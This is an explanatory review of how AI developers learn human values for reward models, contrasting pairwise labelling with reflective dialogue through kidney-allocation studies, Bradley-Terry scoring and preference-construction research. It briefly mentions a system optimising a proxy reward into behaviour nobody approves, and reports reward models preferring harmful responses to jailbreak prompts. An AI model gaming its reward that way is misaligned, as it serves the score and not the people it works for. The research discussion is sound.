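# Reflective dialogue and labelling as ways to learn human values for AI reward design

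## What reward design needs from people's judgements

Reward design turns what people want from an AI system into a score for its behaviour, and developers then train the system to score highly. Some tasks are easy to score, such as chess, where the program wins or loses. For many others, such as advising on a family quarrel or ranking patients for treatment, nobody can write the scoring rule in advance, so developers have to learn it from people's judgements. They can ask people for labels, which are verdicts on single cases given without reasons, such as "acceptable" or "A is better than B". Or an interviewer, now usually a language model, can discuss the cases with people and ask why they judge them as they do. Researchers disagree about which method better captures what people value.

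Kidney allocation is a useful example because several research groups have studied it and the choice is easy to picture. Suppose a hospital network wants software that helps decide which of two patients gets a kidney, and wants it to reflect people's values. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked survey participants to make such choices between fictional patients. In one pair, patient A stood to gain 25 years of life from the transplant, had two elderly dependants and had waited five years. Patient B stood to gain 20 years, had one dependant and had waited seven. The two also differed in weight and in the hours they could expect to work afterwards. Doctors can estimate how many years each patient would gain, but medicine cannot settle how much expected life two extra years of waiting are worth. Such cases often have no single correct answer,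 as *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) points out, so the designers have to take their target from human judgement.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which keeps the US registry for matching kidneys and designs the allocation rules, has tried something close to this. It set out to replace its patient categories with a single points score. To help set the weights, 431 people, most of them transplant-hospital staff, compared pairs of patient profiles (Larkin, 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*). One comparison put a patient with no remaining access to dialysis against one who had waited 10 to 15 years. Participants rated each comparison on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 and could add written comments, which Larkin told the committee to consider alongside the ratings. OPTN paused the wider project in July 2025 (OPTN, 2025,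 *Kidney Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary*).

### From a judgement to a system's behaviour

A person's judgement about two patients goes through several steps before it affects what an AI system does. Elicitation first turns the judgement into a specification, which is the material used for training. This can be labels, a transcript, rules, a scoring guide or a set of stated values. Developers use the specification to build a reward model, which scores the system's behaviour. Training then adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well. After training, the system handles new cases that nobody has judged.

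Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's judgements to set weights in an algorithm that matches kidney patients with donors. Their 289 participants each chose between patients in all 28 pairings of eight profiles. The profiles combined age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (rare or heavy) and general health (skin cancer in remission, or no other major problem). The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which turns many pairwise choices into one score per profile, and used the scores as the weights. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the weights only to break ties. The researchers set this limit because participants had only compared one patient with another, never two with three, so their answers could not justify saving fewer people of a favoured kind.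 Freedman and colleagues also said that medical experts and other stakeholders would have to take part before any real exchange used such weights.

The matching algorithm optimises its scores directly, but most AI systems need a further stage of learning. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback, then using it to train a policy, the system's rule for choosing actions. The training uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score. They described this as separating the "What?" from the "How?". The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. For example, someone who could never design an allocation system may still be able to say which of two allocations is worse.

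Developers of language models use much the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The last step has a well-known weakness because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want. A system that optimises it hard enough can find behaviour that scores well but that nobody would approve of. Leike and colleagues distinguish the alignment of the reward model from the alignment of the policy, because even a perfect record of someone's values does not guarantee a well-behaved system.

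Labelling and dialogue both face that hazard. They differ at an earlier step, in how they turn people's judgements into a specification, and this difference affects what kind of reward model developers can build.

When someone picks patient B, the label records her choice but not her reason. She may care about waiting time as such, care about it only once long dialysis becomes dangerous, or think the patients nearly equal and use waiting time to break the tie. The label is the same in each case, though her next choice could differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pairwise comparison, a label that records which of two options is better, may also hide how strong the preference is. Some interfaces do ask about strength. Lambert describes early language-model work that used an eight-point scale, but the developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training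 the reward model. Labels can still reveal reasons indirectly, but this requires extra cases. For example, a further pair with waits of one year and three years would help to separate concern for waiting as such from concern about dangerous dialysis.

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people. Each participant discussed which patient features matter, chose between patients in three pairs and explained the choices aloud. The interviewers made the first pair a trade-off between two features that the participant had just called relevant. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system can reach the same judgement as a person without reaching it in the same way. Labels test whether the judgements agree. Direct evidence of how a person reached a judgement has to come from another source, such as spoken reasons,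 and those help only if they are accurate.

After a conversation, the specification is the transcript or something distilled from it. A verbal reward model is a language model that scores behaviour after reading what a person said about their values. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built one by giving a language model the whole conversation, a description of the setting and a new case written out as text. The model assigns a probability to a word such as "respectful" and another to "disrespectful", and the behaviour counts as aligned if "respectful" is more probable. Developers could instead let the person revise their labels after the conversation and fit an ordinary reward model to the revised labels. How to ask people about their values and how to score behaviour are separate decisions, and if an experiment changes both at once,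 researchers cannot tell which one made the difference.

### What people mean by dialogue

The word "dialogue" covers at least four practices in this literature, and they carry different risks.

The simplest approach is to have participants explain their labels. For example, a participant picks B and adds "because seven years of dialysis is dangerous". Her explanation narrows down what the label could mean, and nobody has suggested anything to her.

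Another practice is answering adaptive questions, which an interviewer chooses based on earlier answers. For example, the interviewer might ask whether she would still pick B if B had waited only three years. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) proposes that language models ask these questions. It starts from the premise that users have fuzzy preferences and imperfect introspection, so asking them to write out everything they want in one prompt leaves all the work to them. Active learning, an older technique, also adapts to the person, but it typically chooses only the next example to label, whereas a free-form interviewer can ask about a principle.

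An interviewer can also raise considerations against the participant's view, such as whether it should count that patient A has two elderly dependants. The participant may never have thought of this, and the question may change her mind. That makes the practice attractive but also dangerous, because an interviewer who decides which considerations come up has some power over what the participant concludes.

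Finally, people can deliberate in a group, as in deliberative polling, where organisers bring citizens together to discuss an issue and survey their opinions. Group deliberation raises further questions, such as who dominates the discussion and how to combine views that still conflict afterwards. From here on, "reflective dialogue" means a conversation in which one person is asked to explain and test their judgements, and may revise them. The term covers explanation, adaptive questions and counter-considerations, but mostly excludes group deliberation.

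Working systems tend to combine these methods. In Blair and colleagues' system, a person names a value, such as respectfulness, then judges a few deliberately varied examples and explains each verdict. A language model hypothesises which features lie behind the verdicts and suggests others the person might consider. The person responds to both and revisits the examples if their view has changed. The system then selects the case whose classification is most uncertain. It calculates uncertainty as 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₀|, where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities it assigns to "aligned" and "misaligned", so uncertainty is highest when the two are equal. The person judges that case and explains the verdict, and the system adds the answer to the record. Comparing this whole process with labels alone would not show which part had helped.

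Labelling with an extra prompt is still labelling, not dialogue, if nobody asks participants for their reasons. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, a window after each choice named the patient about to receive the kidney and offered buttons to continue or go back. Participants could correct a slip, but nobody asked them to explain their choice.

### Four yardsticks for "better"

Machine-learning researchers usually test a reward model by keeping back some of a person's judgements, called held-out judgements, and counting how many the model predicts correctly. Blair and colleagues, for example, scored each participant's reward model on 20 cases outside its training material. The test is clear, but it treats the held-out judgements as the truth. If the person made them in a hurry, a high score only shows that the model reproduces hurried answers. In Blair and colleagues' study,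 participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, so the conversation may have shaped their answers as well as the model.

Stability describes the person more than the model. One measure is test-retest agreement, or how often someone gives the same answer to the same question on two occasions. Boerstler and colleagues extended this to as many as ten sessions in two weeks, swapping the patients' positions and reordering their features so that participants would be less likely to recognise a repeated pair. They calculated the percentage of a pair's appearances in which a person chose their more frequent option. Someone who picks A in seven sessions out of ten scores 70%, and nobody can score below 50%. Low stability limits how well any model can predict a person's answers, because those answers vary between sessions. High stability doesn't show that the answers are well considered,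 since a participant who has never thought about dependants may ignore them every time.

A different test is to show a person the specification, or the decisions that follow from it, and ask whether they endorse what they see. This can reveal that a model picks the right patient for a reason the person rejects. The test works poorly with a fluent summary, which people may accept because it sounds like something they would say.

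The remaining criterion is usefulness for training at a given cost. Reinforcement learning takes too many attempts for people to judge them all, which Leike and colleagues give as one reason for having a reward model. A small model fitted to labels scores each attempt with little compute. Blair and colleagues warn that querying a language model repeatedly during training can become prohibitively expensive. They suggest having it write a scoring program instead, which would run faster but adapt less to particular cases. Human time also costs money. Lambert treats a preference-data contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks, as one of the smaller ones. Usefulness also includes being able to check the result. Lambert lists as an open question whether models behave as the instructions to their labellers specified, and outsiders have few ways to check.

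A method can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Suppose an invented participant, Maria, quickly labels 60 pairs of kidney patients. A model fitted to 40 of her choices predicts 18 of the other 20, mostly because she tends to choose the patient with more years to gain. An interviewer then asks whether someone who has waited nine years should be passed over for a newcomer with slightly better prospects. Maria says no, and decides that a long wait should outweigh a small difference in expected life. A verbal reward model based on that conversation predicts only 14 of the same 20 choices, but Maria prefers its decisions when she sees both models' decisions side by side. Labelling did better on prediction, and probably on cost, but worse on endorsement. The verbal model might have predicted better than the labelling model if the test had used choices Maria made after the conversation.

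People who favour labelling would say that Maria's 60 choices are the best evidence of what she values, and that they are easy to collect and already in a form that training can use. Those who favour reflective dialogue answer that the matter was so unfamiliar to her that she was partly forming her preferences as she answered, a process called preference construction. They think a good method should help her do this carefully. Sceptics about stated reasons suspect post-hoc rationalisation, in which people explain a judgement with reasons that did not produce it. They worry that a transcript would train the system on Maria's explanation of her choices and miss what drives them.

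## The case for labelling alone

A person can choose which of two patients should get a kidney without knowing why they prefer that patient. Labelling requires only the choice, and its supporters see this as its main advantage because they think explaining a choice is harder than making it.

The interviews by Keswani and colleagues show how hard it can be for people to explain their decisions. After making their choices, the 20 participants read five descriptions of decision strategies and rated how well each matched their own. Many said they had given each patient feature a weight and compared the totals. But when the interviewers asked about the weights, participants could only say that one feature mattered more than another. A developer can estimate the numerical weights from people's choices.

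Research on personalised chatbots compares the two methods more directly. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, used a dataset in which each participant had written instructions for how a language model should treat them. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. Responses fitted to a participant's labels won 76.7% of the time with five labels and 80.2% with ten. However, language models playing the participants supplied much of the labelling and judged the winners, so real people might have ranked the methods differently. Writing one set of instructions is also a much weaker form of self-description than a conversation.

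Labels are also quick to give and easy to combine. *Community Alignment*, a public dataset, holds over 200,000 pairwise comparisons from more than 3,000 people in five countries. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) used the dataset to fit a separate preference model for each of the 2,387 people who gave at least 20 answers.

Researchers can measure errors in labels, for example by checking how often people give the same label when asked again. Random errors do limited damage because they tend to cancel out. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reversed one label in five for a group of simulated users, and a model trained only on those labels still predicted about 81% of choices. The main objections to labelling concern systematic errors, which don't cancel out because they all point the same way.

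### From choices to scores

Most reward models trained on comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues used for kidney exchange. It gives every option a score, *r*, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both patients' scores doesn't change it.

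Suppose a patient's score is 0.10 for each year of life gained plus 0.20 for each year waited. Patient A would gain five more years than B, which is worth 0.5. B has waited two years longer, which is worth 0.4. A's score is therefore 0.1 higher, and the model's probability that the person picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 0.52. If A would gain 15 more years than B instead of five, the gap would be 1.1 and the probability about 0.75.

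Keswani and colleagues showed participants a pair of patients with the same two gaps, though the patients also differed in other ways. Fourteen of the 20 participants chose patient A. One explained that she would decide by years of life because a two-year difference in waiting was small.

Developers estimate the weights from a person's choices by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make those choices as probable as possible. Suppose she picks A in the pair above. In another pair, A would again gain five more years but B has waited four years longer, and she picks B. With weights of 0.10 on years gained and 0.20 on years waited, the model gives her two choices probabilities of 0.52 and 0.57, so the probability of both is about 0.30. If the weight on waiting were only 0.10, that probability would drop to about 0.27, so the higher weight fits her choices better.

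Doubling both weights, to 0.20 and 0.40, raises the probability again, to about 0.35. Her two answers fit one trade-off perfectly, so scaling up both weights always improves the model's fit. Developers penalise large weights to stop them growing indefinitely. With more data, her inconsistencies also limit the weights. The ratio of the weights gives her trade-off, here two years of life for each year of waiting, and their overall size reflects how consistently she applies it.

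Averaging out errors also has a mathematical guarantee in this setting. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a model fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks the options by their average value to the people judging them, provided the random errors follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where people misjudge some kinds of patient more than others.

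### How many labels one person has to give

Training a separate reward model for each chatbot user typically takes thousands of labels per person, according to Shenfeld and colleagues. They instead assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared scoring functions, which might measure things like brevity or formality. Their system learns these functions from many users, so it needs a new user's labels only to estimate the weights. In their tests, this took about 25 times less data than building a model for each user from scratch.

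They also tried it on 28 volunteers. Each compared 30 pairs of responses, and the system used the first 15 comparisons to learn the person's weights. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's usual output and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

Newer results suggest that the benefit of extra labels levels off early. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a personalised reward model predicted chatbot users' choices with 59.8% accuracy when given one of their earlier choices, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Xu and colleagues' model reached 65.5% accuracy with 10 labels from each new simulated user and 66.0% with 50.

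Xu and colleagues also tested real users. With 50 labels from each new user, the personalised model predicted 70.1% of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 64.3% for a single Bradley-Terry model shared by everyone. With 12 labels from each chatbot user, it predicted 81.0% of choices, compared with 78.1% for the shared model. The gap for chatbot users is small, given that there were only 19 new users and that results varied by two or three points between runs.

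So 10 to 20 labels can be enough to adjust a model that has already learned from other people. But none of these studies tested moral trade-offs, and a preference for short answers may be easier to learn than a view about who should get a kidney. The kidney models had far more labels per person. Boerstler and colleagues showed participants 60 pairs in each session, so someone who completed ten sessions gave 600 labels.

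Active learning can reduce the number of labels needed by picking the most informative cases. Suppose Maria's answers so far fit two sets of weights equally well. Both give 0.10 for a year of life, but the first gives 0.05 for a year of waiting and the second gives 0.20. If A gains ten more years and B has waited two years longer, both sets predict that she will pick A, so her answer would do little to distinguish them. If A gains five more years and B has waited five years longer, the first set puts A ahead by 0.25 and the second puts B ahead by 0.5, so her answer would be much more informative.

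Shenfeld and colleagues similarly select each pair by finding the one for which the predictions of the still-plausible weights differ most. Their system performed as well with 15 selected pairs as with more than 40 random ones.

Active learning can also fail, because it uses earlier answers to choose later questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of active learning with random questioning, using simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons between patients. Some of the simulated people changed their preferences partway through. When there were five patient features and the change came early, the better kind of active learning overtook random questioning within about ten comparisons. With ten features and a later change, both kinds often did no better than random questioning, and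 sometimes did worse. Active learning also lost most of its advantage when the simulated person's decision rule was very different from the model's formula. It performed better when the person had stable weights but occasionally picked the wrong patient.

### When the scoring formula is wrong

A formula that adds up weighted features gives every extra year of waiting the same weight, but ten of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many. The interviewers had told participants that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and four people counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Others made one feature depend on another, for example by counting children only if they were young.

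A person might care only whether a patient has waited more than five years. To her, the difference between waiting one year and three means nothing, but the difference between four and six means a lot. A linear model has to give both differences the same value because each is two years. If crossing the five-year line is worth 1 point to her, the model would need a weight of 0 per year for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. The fitted weight will fall somewhere in between, which overrates waiting among new patients and underrates it at the threshold. More labels of the same kind won't solve this, because no single weight fits her rule.

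The usual answer is to keep the labels and change the formula. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed weights with a curve for each feature, which can bend or jump but never change direction. Most of the researchers behind the interviews also worked on this paper. The model adds up the values from the curves and compares the patients, in one version with the Bradley-Terry formula. It can also let one feature change how another counts.

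They tested the model on simulated people whose rules they knew. One simulated person gave a point each to the patient with more years to gain, any patient with dependants and any patient who had waited more than six years, with some random noise added. From this person's comparisons, the model recovered a waiting-time curve that jumped after six years. Across five simulated people, who each made 1,000 comparisons, its average accuracy was 89%, compared with 85% for a linear logistic model.

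The new model's advantage over the linear one nearly disappeared with real people. On Boerstler and colleagues' data, both scored 90% in one study, and in the other the new model scored 90% and the linear one 89%. General-purpose flexible models, such as neural networks and random forests, did slightly worse than the linear one. Linear models therefore seem to predict these choices well even though many people describe non-linear rules. This may be because few test pairs had options on either side of a threshold with everything else balanced. If so, the linear model could still predict poorly in a hospital where such cases were common.

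The curves also show what a model has learned. For one real participant, the fitted model suggested that years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependants. Nobody asked the participant whether this was right, and Cousins and colleagues say that their method still needs studies with users. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a way to check such inferences. It fitted preference models to people's choices, in one experiment with 450 people judging moral dilemmas, and turned the strongest inferences into sentences that participants could affirm or remove. This goes slightly beyond labelling alone, but the model still learns from choices first, and the words only correct what it inferred.

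### Forced choices and equal treatment

A person who thinks two patients have an equal claim may want to toss a coin. If the survey only lets her choose A or B, the label will record a preference she doesn't hold.

This became a public dispute over the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The results suggested that people wanted cars to favour the young over the old, women over men and high-status people over low-status ones. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the format had produced some of these preferences. They asked about 2,350 people in the United States and the United Kingdom simpler versions of the questions. Half had to choose which group the car should save, and the rest could also choose to have it treat both groups equally. On the question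 about men and women, 87.7% of those who had to pick a group saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

A Bradley-Terry reward model would turn the 87.7% into a score gap of about 2. A car that always chose the higher-scoring option would then save the women every time, which almost nobody in the other group wanted.

In a published reply, the Moral Machine team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) disputed how much could be concluded from this result. They pointed out that the first two answers mentioned killing but the equal-treatment answer did not, and suggested that people would find it less attractive if it said that the car should "indiscriminately kill" members of both groups. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality fell by at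 least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. It was still 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for social status, but 53.1% now wanted the car to favour people who obey the law.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that users could adjust for each feature after judging the crashes, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The final positions for 585,531 users confirmed the strong preferences for saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, the young over the old and lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones. For gender, fitness and two other features where the original preference had been weak, the most common position was equality. The two measures clearly conflicted only on social status, where people's choices had favoured high-status characters but their slider positions indicated equal treatment. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own choices,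 which may have encouraged agreement, although the pattern was similar among users who had moved that slider.

Evidence from both sides points to a fairly easy fix, which is to include a tie or a lottery among the answers. This would still be labelling, and it would let people who knowingly want equal treatment say so. The Moral Machine sliders suggest that many of the other preferences would remain. Social status is a harder case, because people may favour high-status patients without noticing. A survey that asked only about individual cases would pass that bias on to the reward model, and exposing it would require a question about the general policy.

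### Information the model never receives

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's labels but is missing from the model's input. It might be the labeller's identity, income or mood, or the instructions they were following.

They give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, so they each lose 1 unit of value. The other 20% need it badly and gain 20 units each. Showing the information is worth 3.2 units to the average user, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained without data on users' incomes will score it below leaving the information out.

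Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled labels ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by how often it wins against the others on average. They also proved that no method can always recover the average value of each option from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because the labels don't record how much each person stands to gain. Borda voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, and labellers would have the same incentive.

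When labellers are evenly split, a shared reward model can suit none of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A reward model shared between them gives both styles about the same score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to detect the problem from the labels. Their model gives each response a distribution of scores, which is wide where labels conflict for reasons missing from the model's input. They tested it on a dataset in which some labellers had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the model's input didn't include which criterion each labeller had used. They then tested the reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured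 how often each model preferred the harmful response to a safe one.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, using the low end of each score distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version in the last row had roughly half as many failures as the ordinary mixed model and scored two points lower on helpfulness. It did this without information about which labels served which purpose.

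Recording more of the context is a simpler remedy where developers can do it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) criticises the distributional approach for ignoring that a labeller's hidden context carries over from one label to the next. A model that knows which labels came from Maria can learn her preferences separately, as the personalised models above do. Developers can then decide openly how to weigh her views against other people's, whereas a pooled model sets that weighting by default.

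Fitting a separate model to each person doesn't help when the same person assumes different context from one case to the next. Several of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their decision. Without that information, a person may guess, and might imagine a small child in one case and a grown-up one in another, while the model's input is "one dependant" in both. A wide score distribution could show that something is missing, but not that it is the child's age. Developers could add age to the profiles and collect new labels, but only if they had thought of it.

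## The case for reflective dialogue

In a conversation, a participant can raise something the survey's designers never thought of, such as a dependant's age. This is a modest argument for dialogue, since the designers could use a few interviews to improve the survey and then go back to collecting labels. Supporters of reflective dialogue make the bolder claim that on unfamiliar questions people have values but often nothing definite to record as a label, so whoever asks the question should help them form a preference.

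### Values without ready preferences

Fischhoff (2006) argues in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. For example, someone may care about both saving years of life and treating patients fairly without ever having decided how many years of life would justify making another patient wait longer. A survey about kidney patients would require them to decide that number on the spot. Blair and colleagues built their dialogue system around this view, which they trace to Fischhoff's 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*

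Many researchers, however, have assumed that people already hold fairly well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out without altering them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein called this assumption an "article of faith" in their 1980 chapter *Knowing What You Want*.

In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review, Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to describe three views of what people do when they state their values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, just as people might report their values with some error, as they do their body temperature. The second calls them as they are, just as people might know their values as directly as they know the multiplication table. The third says the pitches are nothing until he calls them, just as people might form their values only when asked about them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third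 view.

If people already hold a value before they are asked about it, collecting more labels will average out the errors in measuring it. But if they form a preference while answering, their answer depends partly on the question, and asking the same kind of question again will repeat its influence.

Some evidence suggests that people can have firm values about which outcomes are worse without having firm dollar values for them. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) describe a study that asked people how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society. One group compared each death with a loss of $1 million and gave a multiplier, such as 2 for twice as serious. Another group used a loss of $10,000. If people had a dollar value in mind, the second group's multipliers should have been 100 times larger, but they were almost identical. The average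 for a death caused by alcohol was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, and the two groups' averages for the 34 causes had a correlation of 0.94. People agreed about which deaths were worse, but the dollar values implied by their answers differed by a factor of about 100.

Gregory and colleagues accept that there may be other explanations, but theirs is that people find it easy to put a price on groceries because they buy them all the time, harder to price cars and homes, and perhaps impossible to price wilderness or clean air. Few people have practice trading one patient's years of life against another's years of waiting, so they probably find kidney allocation difficult too.

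### How the question format changes the answer

Psychologists found their best-known evidence for preference construction by asking people about the same options in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of these experiments at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. In one pair of bets, each worth nine chips on average, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

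Players chose the two bets about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of the players who had just chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher. Slovic explains that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

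Economists tried hard to eliminate these "preference reversals". David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly because psychologists were running the experiment. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent and had economists run the study, but the reversals persisted. In a later experiment, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced only 10% of reversals to circular choices. In the other 90%, people valued a bet differently when pricing it than when choosing.

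Another of Slovic's examples applies more directly to pairwise comparisons. Participants considered two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose between them, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. The researchers used these answers to infer which programme each person would have chosen at the original figures, and only 4% favoured the one that saved more lives.

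The proposed explanation is that people tend to choose whichever option is better on the most important feature. This is easier than working out a trade-off and easier to justify afterwards. If people choose between kidney patients in the same way, pairwise comparisons will exaggerate the weight of whatever feature each person finds most important. A reward model could then predict a person's choices very well and still get wrong the trade-off they would accept if they thought about it directly.

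These experiments weaken the idea that labels are a neutral record of what people value. But they compared choices with prices and matching figures, not with conversations, so they don't show that dialogue is better. Slovic also notes that there is no special reason to treat a choice as someone's "true" preference, and the same applies to a view someone reaches by talking.

Two groups of economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where participants traded repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money for being inconsistent. This is some evidence that people can make their answers consistent when they see them conflict. An interviewer can point out these conflicts, which a survey that only collects labels never does. But an interviewer can't penalise inconsistency as a market does, and a person might still reject a consistent view after more thought.

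### Building a view with help

Drawing on this research, Gregory and colleagues argued that a survey asking how much people would pay to protect something like a wetland has to work as a kind of tutorial. They said its designers should see themselves as architects who help people build a defensible statement of value, not as archaeologists who uncover an existing one. Since there is no true price to check the answers against, they proposed judging a survey by its process.

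Part of Gregory and colleagues' advice was to break the question up, because people who give one overall verdict on something complicated tend to simplify, often without realising it, and can lose sight of things they care about. They wanted researchers to find out which attributes matter to people, describe the options in those terms and ask about the trade-offs between them. An interviewer could do this with kidney patients by asking about waiting time and dependants separately before asking for a choice.

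They also wanted to exclude legally or ethically irrelevant considerations. For example, they suspected that people would pay a different amount to restore a damaged habitat if a company they detested had caused the damage, although the law treats blame as irrelevant to the habitat's value. A single figure would mix blame with the habitat's value. A label has the same problem, but an interviewer can find out that a participant passed over a patient because he used to drink, and ask whether the hospital should take that into account.

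Gregory and colleagues had in mind a structured exercise from decision analysis, not a free conversation. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) offers a reason to go further. It argues that people's ethical views about the environment fit badly with the direct, emotionally neutral questions that surveys normally use.

Interviewers who help people build preferences need standards for doing it well. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) call for such standards, a "building code", in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*. The related paper *Measuring Labile Values* warns that an interviewer can introduce random errors, systematic errors or unduly extreme judgements.

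Slovic describes how the philosopher Douglas MacLean applied the problem to medicine. Under the usual model of shared decisions, the doctor supplies information and the patient decides, which is supposed to protect the patient's autonomy. But if patients form their preferences while the doctor explains the options, the explanation has already influenced the decision. MacLean concluded that doctors should help patients form a view consciously, without dominating them. He thought this required a longer, more interactive conversation, but he offered no simple rules for it.

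Supporters of dialogue can point out that labelling also influences people, through the survey's choice of features and its answer format, and that participants have no chance to object. An interviewer's influence is at least visible in the transcript, but it can also be stronger, especially when the interviewer suggests new considerations.

### Better judgements or better communication

Dialogue could have two different benefits, which its supporters sometimes confuse. A conversation might improve people's judgements, for example by making Maria think about patients who have waited nine years. Or it might only help her communicate her judgements, by letting her say that waiting matters to her once it becomes dangerous. Fischhoff (2006), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, makes a similar distinction between working out a value for a specific question and expressing it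 publicly, either of which people can find difficult.

It is often hard to tell whether someone has not considered a case or has just forgotten to mention it. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* describes a participant who had to write down which email addresses a website should accept. The participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". They may never have thought about university addresses, or they may always have been happy to accept them and forgotten to say so. A question about an ".edu" address would have helped in either case.

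Blair and colleagues found signs of both benefits. In their first study, participants decided whether a simulated agent was behaving respectfully, and several said afterwards that their idea of respect had changed. Many had begun with simple rules about staying within boundaries. Some said the system's suggestions had given them new ways to think about respect, while others said the suggestions had helped them narrow down what mattered. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a comparison of participants' judgements before and after.

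In the second study, about driverless-car dilemmas, only one of the nine participants chose to revise their explanations. The reward models that used the reflective dialogue still predicted participants' choices better than models without it. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection improves communication even when people's views are fixed. That is plausible, but a participant who didn't revise an explanation might still have changed their mind and told the system so in their next answer.

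An experiment could distinguish the two benefits by asking people to judge the same cases before and after the dialogue. A reward model based on the dialogue should predict both sets of judgements about equally well if the dialogue only communicates existing views, and should predict the later set better if it changes them. Blair and colleagues collected their test labels only after the dialogue, so their results can't separate the two benefits. A clear difference would show that people's views had changed, but not that they had improved.

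If dialogue only helps people communicate their judgements, developers can check a verbal reward model against labels those people gave before the dialogue. If dialogue improves the judgements themselves, the earlier labels are the wrong standard for this check.

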